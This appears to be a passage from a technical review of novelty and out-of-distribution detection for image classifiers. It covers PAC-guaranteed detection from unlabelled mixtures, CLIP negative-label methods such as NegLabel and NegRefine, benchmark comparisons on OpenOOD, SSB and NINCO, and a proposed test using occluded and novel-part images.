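In many applications, the available data already contain real novelties mixed with familiar examples. A net pulled through a stream, for instance, collects an unsorted mix of known and unknown insects. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) showed how to use such a set without labelling it.

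Their method needs a clean set containing only known classes, an unlabelled mixture, and the share $\alpha$ of novel items in the mixture. It takes an existing anomaly detector and scores both sets, with high scores for anomalies. If $F(t)$ is the share of items scoring at most $t$, then the mixture is a weighted average of its two parts:

$$F_{\text{mix}}(t) = (1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{known}}(t) + \alpha\, F_{\text{novel}}(t)$$

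Rearranging gives the scores of the novel items, though nobody has identified a single one:

$$F_{\text{novel}}(t) = \frac{F_{\text{mix}}(t) - (1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{known}}(t)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose 10% of the insects in the net are novel, and the scores fall as follows.

| Threshold | Known insects at or below it | Mixture at or below it | Novel insects at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85% | 77% | 5% |
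| 5 | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 6 | 95% | 88.5% | 30% |

For a threshold of 5, the last column is (0.82 − 0.9 × 0.90)/0.1 = 0.10. To detect 95% of the novel insects, we need a threshold of 4, which also wrongly flags 15% of the known ones. We can find this threshold with this method without labelled novelties.

Dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies errors. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an error of one percentage point in the mixture column becomes ten in the novel column. Liu and colleagues prove how much data is enough. Let $q$ be the share of novelties we aim to miss, $\varepsilon$ the extra share we tolerate because the samples are finite, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. If each set has $n$ items, with

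$$n > \frac12 \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the method detects at least a share $1-q-\varepsilon$ of novel items. With $q$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ all at 0.05 and $\alpha = 0.1$, each set needs about 315,000 items to guarantee 90% detection. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it needs about 35 million. The bound is loose, and in experiments the method came close to its 95% target on handwritten digits and small ImageNet pictures with 10,000 items or fewer.

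An upper bound on $\alpha$ is also enough for the guarantee, provided that novel items don't tend to score lower than known ones. But a loose bound leads to more false alarms. If we set $\alpha$ to 0.11 in the example when the true value is 0.10, the formula counts some known insects as novel ones with low scores. To bring the estimated share of missed novelties down to 5%, we would have to lower the threshold until we flagged at least 45% of the known insects. In Liu and colleagues' tests, overestimating $\alpha$ by up to one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by as much as 24.6 percentage points. We can't determine $\alpha$ from the data alone, since any larger value also fits if we assume that some novelties score exactly like known items.

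The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, because a poor detector raises more false alarms. On six standard data sets, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85%. The guarantee makes the method useful for safety, but it doesn't change what the score measures. If winged elephants get the same scores as ordinary ones, the detector can catch 95% of them only by flagging 95% of all elephants.

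The guarantee also assumes that future novelties come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their share may change. This assumption is reasonable for a stream sampled every month, but much less so for a road where a new kind of vehicle appears.

### Matching a picture to other words

Collecting pictures of everything else is impractical, but dictionaries already list much of it. *Vision–language models* make these lists usable because they can compare pictures with text. CLIP, the best known, has one encoder for pictures and another for text. Its training on a very large number of captioned pictures pulled each picture's representation towards that of its caption. To classify a picture, we choose the class name whose representation has the highest cosine similarity $s$ to the picture's.

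The simplest detector built on CLIP, MCM (2022), applies a softmax to the similarities with the known class names and flags pictures with a low top probability. This is familiarity again. Jiang and colleagues added *negative labels*, words for things outside the known classes. Their method, NegLabel, takes the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database, and keeps the 10,000 least similar to the known names. The score is the known names' share of the total:

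$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(x,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(x,y_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s(x,\tilde y_j)/\tau}}$$

Here the $y_i$ are the $K$ known names, the $\tilde y_j$ are the $M$ negative labels, and $\tau = 0.01$. A low score signals an anomaly. Correct pairs in CLIP typically have similarities of only about 0.3, and incorrect ones about 0.1, so the small $\tau$ magnifies the differences.

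Suppose a photograph of a tapir has a similarity of 0.26 with "elephant", the only known name, and 0.31 with "tapir", a negative label. If we ignore the other words, the score is $1/(1+e^5)$, or 0.007. The score would stay the same if both similarities fell by 0.05. A weak match to the known class therefore isn't enough to flag a picture, because some other word has to match better. That better match is the kind of positive evidence required under the broad reading of the question.

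Many weak clues can also combine into stronger evidence. Suppose each negative label independently matches a known picture 1% of the time and a novel picture 1.2% of the time. With 1,000 labels, known pictures average 10 matches and novel ones 12, and counting matches gives an AUROC of about 67%. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 120, and the AUROC is about 91%. Real labels overlap in meaning, so the gain eventually stops. NegLabel's average AUROC was 91.6% with 1,000 labels, 94.2% with 10,000 and 92.7% with 50,000.

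Jiang and colleagues also tested the two sources of evidence separately, with ImageNet as the known data. The table shows AUROCs for a simplified version of the method.

| Evidence used | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity to a known name | 87.8% | 89.1% | 88.4% | 82.3% | 86.9% |
| Number of negative labels matched | 99.0% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
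| Both, in the formula above | 99.3% | 95.1% | 90.9% | 89.8% | 93.8% |

On the wild plants of iNaturalist, the detector found nearly all the novelties even when it ignored the known classes. Among the methods in this report, this comes closest to detecting novelty by the presence of new features rather than the absence of familiar ones. On Places, a collection of scenes, the same score was little better than guessing. Using the known classes and the negative labels together worked best. Counting matches above a fixed threshold is crude, so the middle row may understate how well negative labels can work alone.

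The complete method had an average AUROC of 94.2% and an FPR95 of 25.4%, compared with 90.8% and 43.9% for MCM. Small choices affected its AUROC a lot. It fell to 91.3% when the phrase before each label was "A photo of a" instead of "The nice", and to 88.2%, below MCM, when titles from the English Wikipedia replaced WordNet.

### When the word list goes wrong

*NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) identified several ways negative labels cause false alarms. Some labels name a subcategory of a known class. A picture of a daisy had a similarity of 0.319 with "daisy" but 0.348 with "blue-eyed african daisy". Other labels are proper nouns. A picture of an ordinary beach matched "costa rica" better than "beach". Errors also occur when a picture fits several labels. A picture of a bee on a flower had a similarity of 0.302 with "bee" but 0.319 with "tickseed sunflower", so the flower made the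 bee look novel.

NegRefine uses a language model to remove subcategories and proper nouns from its negative labels. For mixed pictures, it joins the name of a known class to a negative label and checks whether the combination fits better than the negative label alone. "Bee and tickseed sunflower" scored 0.344 and "tickseed sunflower" scored 0.319, so the method counts the result as evidence for a known class.

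The table shows AUROCs on ImageNet with the same CLIP model. The average covers four collections that contain few images of known classes. This precaution matters because an earlier manual check found that 59.5% of sampled pictures from Places showed ImageNet classes.

| Method | Words used | NINCO (near-OOD) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Known names only | 74.3% | 86.0% |
| NegLabel | Known names and dissimilar words | 77.3% | 89.3% |
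| CSP | As NegLabel, with adjectives attached to broad categories | 77.9% | 90.0% |
| NegRefine | As CSP, after filtering, with joint descriptions | 81.9% | 91.8% |

NegLabel's weakness on NINCO probably comes from discarding the words closest to the known names, which it does to avoid false alarms on known pictures. If "elephant" is a known name, NegLabel will likely discard "mammoth", and a picture of a mammoth then has no better match than "elephant".

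*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) keeps the close words and doesn't need the known class names. It groups the training pictures into clusters, labels each cluster with the word that is most often the best match for its pictures, and treats every other word as negative. With a small CLIP model, it had an average AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD pictures, compared with 76.7% for AdaNeg, a version of NegLabel that adapts to the test pictures as they arrive, and 77.6% for SynOOD, which trains on synthetic outliers. On far-OOD pictures, ClusterMine did worse than the other two, with 89.6% against about 96% for each.

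The same study casts doubt on how much negative words help in larger models. With a larger CLIP model and six collections of novel images, MCM reached 92.5% using only the names of the known classes. NegLabel reached 89.3% with its usual 10,000 words and 92.3% with 40,000. ClusterMine scored highest, at 94.6%, but a linear classifier trained on CLIP's own guesses at the known classes reached 94.5%. With a good enough representation, familiarity alone can apparently match the results from a dictionary of alternatives.

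Methods from 2026 replace the dictionary with a generative model. *NegAS* (2026) gives GPT-4o the known class names and asks for names of other things, aiming for labels that are visually similar to the known classes but differ in meaning. It then applies these labels to individual objects in a picture. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses models that take both pictures and text to describe possible outliers over several rounds of dialogue. An earlier method, EOE, used a language model and text alone. Generative methods could suggest "mammoth", a label NegLabel had deleted, but the novelties are now a model's guesses about what might turn up.

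### Is a class still novel if the model has met it?

CLIP's captions very probably included many of the plants in iNaturalist. WordNet contains many of their names, and *OT-DETECTOR* (2025) points out that NegLabel's labels can even identify the true class of an iNaturalist picture. A system that names the plant correctly has recognised it, so its success is poor evidence that it can detect the unknown.

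Jiang and colleagues consider it fair to use a word list that may include the novel classes' names, as long as the list is large and general, just as researchers accept tests of CLIP on classes that may have appeared in its training data. They also tested an idea from earlier work, adding the true names of the novel classes to the known ones, and treated it as an oracle. Its AUROC was 96.9%, compared with NegLabel's 94.2%. A general dictionary therefore provided most of the benefit of knowing the names, either because it is a good substitute for them or because it already contained many of them.

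Whether the objection matters depends on the use. In the stream survey, a novel insect is one outside the 54 trained taxa, and the entomologists want it recognised as such even if CLIP's training data included it under another name. But a high score on that kind of test is only weak evidence about detecting a newly discovered species or a vehicle first built after the model was trained. Testing that would require objects made or photographed for the first time after the pretraining data was collected, and none of the results above come from such a test.

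Training large models on more data doesn't remove the problem either. Even the biggest network Li and colleagues tested left some novel classes overlapping with known ones. When an object is absent from both the pictures and the words, the outcome depends on its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. For example, CLIP may match a hoverboard to "skateboard". The detector then flags the hoverboard if "skateboard" is a negative label, but accepts it if "skateboard" is a known class.

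NegLabel's score for an object that resembles nothing also depends, oddly, on how many negative labels are used at once. Suppose a picture matches 1,000 known names and 10,000 negative labels equally badly. The score is 1,000/11,000, or 0.09, so the detector flags the picture only because there are more negative labels than known names. But NegLabel normally divides its negative labels into 100 groups, scores the picture against each group and averages the results. The same picture then scores 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, and may well pass as known.

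The running example applies this to the three test cases, using invented similarities. "Elephant" is the only known name, and the detector flags scores below 0.5.

| Picture | "Elephant" | Best negative label | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elephant | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.9999 | No |
| Novel animal with a name on the list | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Novel animal without one | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.95 | No, wrongly |
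| Elephant half behind a plain wall | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.95 | No |
| Elephant half behind a striking mural | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.05 | Yes, wrongly |
| Elephant with wings | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.98 | No, wrongly |
| Elephant beside a tapir | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.27 | Yes |

The winged elephant passes because "elephant" is still the best single word for it. A label such as "winged elephant" might catch it, but somebody would have to think of that label first. The elephant beside the tapir shows a drawback of NegRefine's joint descriptions. "Elephant and tapir" would fit the picture better than "tapir" alone, so the rule that gets the bee on the flower accepted would also count in favour of accepting the tapir. Accepting the bee is correct on ImageNet, which gives each picture one label, but on a road the second object may be the one that matters.

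The half-hidden elephant and the unnamed animal have identical scores, just as they had identical logits when elephants were the detector's only known class. To catch the unnamed animal, we could add a rule that flags any picture with low similarity to every word, known or negative. But that rule would also flag the half-hidden elephant, again because nothing familiar produced a strong enough response.

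## How do the approaches compare on the same benchmarks?

The results in the previous sections come from different networks, known classes and novel pictures, so we can't compare most of them directly. A fair comparison needs the same trained network, or at least the same design, and the same known and novel pictures.

### The main test sets

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets up a shared benchmark for image classifiers and tests about 40 methods on it. The benchmark has four sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 of those ImageNet classes. Each comes with near-OOD and far-OOD collections. For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the far-OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

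ImageNet's classes are too varied to allow sorting novelties by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections by how well detectors did on them. On ImageNet, "near-OOD" therefore means roughly "hard for existing detectors", and detectors' worse performance on it is expected.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), by Vaze and colleagues, aims to test new classes without changing the style of the pictures. They summed each candidate class's distances to all 1,000 ImageNet classes in WordNet's tree of meanings, then put 1,000 classes with small totals in the hard split and 1,000 with large totals in the easy one. The hard split lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 percentage points, whereas testing on 10,000 random novel classes instead of 1,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. Because the total covers every known class, a novel class with one very close relative can still end up in the easy split.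 SSB also has splits for birds, cars and aircraft, based on attributes such as a bird's bill shape.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, introduced NINCO, which has 5,879 pictures in 64 novel classes. They inspected every picture and discarded any in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) presents a larger collection for the same purpose, with 31,807 manually curated pictures from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

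*Full-spectrum* tests add altered pictures of known classes and count them as normal, so a detector that flags a blurred photo of a dog makes an error. In OpenOOD, the added pictures include images with noise, blur or simulated weather (ImageNet-C), artistic versions (ImageNet-R) and newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2).

### The principles side by side

The table compares the principles on ResNet-18 networks, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. The AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance, ViM and outlier exposure come from Zhang and colleagues. The other values are averages of results from Pasarkar and Dieng, who ran the same trained networks in 2026. The two studies agree almost exactly on the scores they both tested. Pasarkar and Dieng have an interest in promoting their own detector, but the table doesn't include it.

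OpenOOD reverses the usual definition of FPR95 and measures the rate of false alarms when a detector catches 95% of the novelties. Pasarkar and Dieng appear to follow this convention, so the last two columns are not comparable with FPR95 values from studies that use the usual definition.

| Principle | Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Reversed FPR95, near | Reversed FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
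| Logit | Max softmax | 80.3% | 77.8% | 54.8% | 58.7% |
| Distance | KNN | 80.2% | 82.4% | 61.2% | 53.6% |
| Distance | Mahalanobis | 58.7% | 69.4% | – | – |
| Residual, with logits | ViM | 75.0% | 81.7% | – | – |
| Reconstruction | KPCA | 73.5% | 84.1% | 65.3% | 48.9% |
| Outside data | Outlier exposure | 88.3% | 81.4% | – | – |
| Density | None tested | – | – | – | – |

KPCA applies a nonlinear transformation to a picture's features, then rebuilds them from the main directions of the training data. It had the best AUROC on far-OOD pictures but did worse than max softmax on near-OOD ones. This fits the earlier evidence that directions the classifier does not use are better for detecting a change of image style than a new class. The energy score, which is usually close to the max logit, reached 80.9% on near-OOD and 79.8% on far-OOD pictures.

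Outlier exposure led by 8 percentage points on near-OOD images but did worse than KNN on far-OOD ones. The outlier images it trains on share no classes with the test data, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these images resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD datasets.

The results depend more on the specific method than on the principle behind it. On near-OOD images, KNN and Mahalanobis distance differ by more than 21 points, although both measure distance. KPCA may also be at a disadvantage, because Pasarkar and Dieng used its recommended settings without adjusting them to each data set.

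The comparison by Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover density because they left out generative models, which had not yet worked at ImageNet scale and were generally less competitive. The closest matched evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who found that the density of learned features did about as well as nearest-neighbour distance when both used the same encoder.

### No method wins everywhere

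Zhang and colleagues found no method that was consistently best. Among scores that work on an ordinary trained classifier, KNN had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 (90.6%), but on ImageNet it fell to 71.1%, below max softmax at 76.0%. ASH, which removes most of a picture's activations and scales up the rest before computing the energy score, had the highest near-OOD AUROC of these scores on ImageNet (78.2%), but only 75.3% on CIFAR-10, where max softmax had 88.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 11 methods on many networks and likewise found that most did not consistently improve on max softmax.

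The ranking of the methods can change with the network's design, even on the same data. The next table shows AUROCs averaged from Pasarkar and Dieng's results for two ImageNet classifiers. AdaSCALE is related to ASH, but it keeps all the activations and adjusts how much it scales them for each image.

| Method | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | Vision transformer, near | Vision transformer, far |
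|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | 76.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% | 86.0% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| AdaSCALE | 84.4% | 97.3% | 74.0% | 88.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, rescaled features | 77.6% | 90.4% | 81.0% | 92.8% |
| KPCA | 49.1% | 83.9% | 60.9% | 80.1% |

AdaSCALE came first on the ResNet-50. It refines familiarity-based detection, since its score still comes from the logits of the known classes. On the transformer, a distance-based detector came first and ASH was hardly better than guessing. Pasarkar and Dieng note that scaling methods rely on average activations being stronger for known pictures than for novel ones, which isn't necessarily true in transformers. The same gap in activation strength first suggested the Familiarity Hypothesis, so its absence in some networks affects which detectors work.

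Even the best result includes many errors. On the ResNet-50, AdaSCALE had to wrongly flag an average of 51.8% of the known pictures to catch 95% of the near-OOD ones.

Training methods also affect the scores. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which trains on blends of several altered copies of each picture, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 from 78.2% to 82.2%, but raised max softmax's by only 1.5 points. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. On a CIFAR-10 network, Mixup lowered the max logit's average AUROC on six OOD collections from 94.4% to 86.6%, though the network's accuracy rose slightly. It made almost no difference on novel classes held out from similar data.

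Many methods also have settings to choose, and several early studies chose them using the test images. Zhang and colleagues instead use separate novel classes reserved for tuning, and Pasarkar and Dieng use random noise images. Using noise avoids leaking information about the novel classes, but settings that detect noise well may detect a new species poorly. Wang and colleagues found that the best setting for ReAct, a method that caps unusually strong activations, differed from one OOD collection to another, so a user who doesn't know what novelties to expect can't choose that setting reliably.

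### Accuracy and detection

A simpler way to improve detection may be to train a better classifier. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network with three methods on five standard data sets and found a correlation of 0.95 between its accuracy on the known classes and its AUROC on novel ones. Some of this probably reflects the data sets, since handwritten digits are easier than small photographs for both tasks. Across different network designs on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard split and 0.63 for the easy one. The cleanest comparison used five ResNets of different depths, all trained on the same classes, and gave correlations of 0.99 and 1.00.

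Vaze and colleagues then improved the classifier through longer training, more varied changes to the training pictures and label smoothing, which makes the target probabilities less extreme. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC of max softmax rose from 57.7% to 82.7%, and the max logit reached 83.0%. ARPL+CS, a leading specialised method, rose from 78.2% to 82.5% with a similar recipe. Averaged over all the data sets, its AUROC differed from the max logit's by 0.03 points. Much of the specialised methods' apparent lead had come from comparing them with poorly trained classifiers.

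Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers are also better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. The Familiarity Hypothesis offers another explanation. If a better classifier's features respond more reliably to known objects, a weak response is stronger evidence that no known object is there.

More accurate networks aren't better at detection in every comparison. The two transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested were about 5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 but not clearly better at detection. Wang and colleagues found that detection tended to improve with accuracy on small data sets but worsen with it on large ones. However, they compared different training methods, while the near-perfect correlations came from changing only the depth of the network. Accuracy may therefore predict detection well within one family of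 networks but poorly across training methods.

### What changes at scale

Wang and colleagues also tested whether methods that did well on small data sets did well on large ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, outlier exposure raised the max logit's average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6% on the six OOD collections, but on larger benchmarks it often made detection worse. The table shows the max logit's AUROC on the hard splits of the SSB, with outside pictures from either Places or YFCC15M, a large collection of Flickr photographs.

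| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.1% | 79.3% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Outlier exposure, Places | 75.6% | 73.8% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Outlier exposure, YFCC15M | 72.6% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 66.6% |

Wang and colleagues traced the difference to the outside data. In the small tests, the training pictures most similar to a novel test picture usually came from the outside collection. This happened much less consistently in the large tests, and detection got worse as the distance between the outside data and the test novelties grew.

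In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) compared how methods performed on outside classes used in training and on unknown classes that appeared only in the test. They made three splits of ImageNet into known, outside and unknown classes. In one split, all the known classes are dogs. Most methods worked well on the outside classes but poorly on the unknown ones, especially in the harder splits.

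The max logit and the energy score, which both depend on the overall size of the activations, gave the most consistent results in Wang and colleagues' study. At ImageNet scale, however, activation size helped mainly to distinguish artistic images of known classes from photographs, and hardly helped to identify new classes. On the hard ImageNet split, which tests new classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 75.05% with the max logit and 75.01% with max softmax, which discards much of the information about size. On ImageNet-R, which contains the artistic images, the scores were 86.7% and 80.5%.

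Wang and colleagues count flagging the painting as a success because they also want to detect covariate shift, but in a full-spectrum test it is a mistake because altered pictures count as normal. When Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on ImageNet, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. Max softmax fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The best combination they found, AugMix with a score that compares activations with those of each known class, reached only 69.7%.

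### Known objects in the novel pictures

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for objects from ImageNet classes in 400 random pictures from each of the common OOD collections for ImageNet. They found them in 57.0% of the pictures from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants. Some errors come from overlapping labels, as when a collection has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has "hay". Others are accidental, such as the many "striped" pictures in Textures that show zebras, an ImageNet class.

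To estimate how much this distorts a score, suppose a perfect detector flags every picture without a known object, and gives the 41.6% of SSB-hard pictures with known objects the same scores as ordinary ImageNet pictures. Its AUROC would be 0.584 + 0.416/2, or about 79%. To flag 95% of SSB-hard, it would also have to flag 88% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. That 88% would be its FPR95 as OpenOOD defines it, which is worse than the 74.5% for max softmax on the ResNet-50.

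Cleaning the test collections can also change how methods compare. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the pictures with known objects from their Species sample, FPR95 improved by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 25.6% for max softmax, so the uncleaned sample had understated the advantage of Mahalanobis distance.

### Style changes and easy novelties

When the known and novel pictures come from different sources, a detector can respond to the source instead of the class. Wang and colleagues compared activations at several depths of a CIFAR-10 network. Pictures of house numbers already produced different activations from the training data in the early layers, which respond to edges and simple textures. Held-out CIFAR-10 classes produced activations much like those of the known classes in these layers, and differed only in later ones. Zhang and colleagues excluded some popular collections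 because resizing had left visible artefacts that revealed which pictures were novel.

Most OOD datasets used in earlier research fall into OpenOOD's far-OOD group. Progress on these has been faster than on near-OOD images, possibly because researchers designed their methods for these datasets. With the ResNet-50, AdaSCALE reached an AUROC of 98.3% on iNaturalist, a far-OOD dataset, but 81.7% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD one. Averaging over both groups can overstate how reliably a detector handles classes similar to the known ones.

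Many detectors that worked well on natural photographs failed to flag images that seem easier to detect. Bitterwolf and colleagues made these simple artificial images to resemble what a faulty camera might produce.

### A test that separates novelty from lost familiarity

On the usual benchmarks, a detector that responds to new features can get the same score as one that responds only to missing familiar features. In most of the novel pictures, an unfamiliar object replaces a familiar one, so new features appear and familiar ones disappear together. Most of the known pictures show reasonably clear, complete objects.

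Full-spectrum tests show how detectors respond when familiar features are missing but no new object is present, because they include images degraded by blur and noise. They do not systematically test objects hidden behind other things. The standard collections also have no controlled set of known objects with novel parts, although factory data sets such as MVTec LOCO contain familiar parts in wrong arrangements.

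Some pictures show known objects beside novel ones, but the cleaning rule behind NINCO removes them. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox, a novel class, with oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the picture. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that the test should not penalise it for this. That is reasonable if the task is to check whether a picture contains anything known. But the transformer still missed the flying fox, which matters if the task is to detect anything unknown, and a detector might miss the novel animal beside the elephant in the same way.

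The running example shows how much the choice of pictures could matter. The first column below gives the AUROC when ordinary elephants are normal and the novel animal is the only anomaly. The second column adds half-hidden elephants to the normal pictures, and winged elephants and elephants beside the novel animal to the anomalies. Within the normal and anomalous groups, each kind of picture is equally common, and a tie counts as half.

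| Score | Usual test | Test with all three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Lowest logit of any region | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Residual | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The max logit scores perfectly on the usual test but does worse than chance on the other. The residual looks useless on the usual test, yet it ties for first place when the other cases are included.

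A version of this test with photographs would start with pictures of known objects and make matched copies of each. In one set of copies, a wall or a branch would cover more and more of the object, and people should confirm that they can still recognise what is left. Another copy would give the object a part that no known class has, and a third would place a complete novel object beside the known object.

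Every edit needs a control, because a detector might respond to the editing itself. For the novel part, the control could be a familiar object of the same size, pasted in the same place so that it covers no more of the animal. For the second object, the control could be another known animal. The main measure would be how often the detector gives the novel version a higher anomaly score than its control. Reporting each case separately would keep a good score on whole novel objects from hiding a failure on added parts. The test should also set a threshold using ordinary pictures of known animals and report how many pictures of half-hidden known animals the detector flags at that threshold.

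The labels should list every object in a picture, known or novel, so that users can decide whether a flying fox among oranges counts as an anomaly. Researchers should choose the detector's settings using only known pictures, since examples of the edits would teach the detector what to look for. The test also needs some parts and objects that were in the network's pretraining data and some that were not. Comparing the two groups would show whether the encoder must have learned what wings look like before the detector can respond to them.
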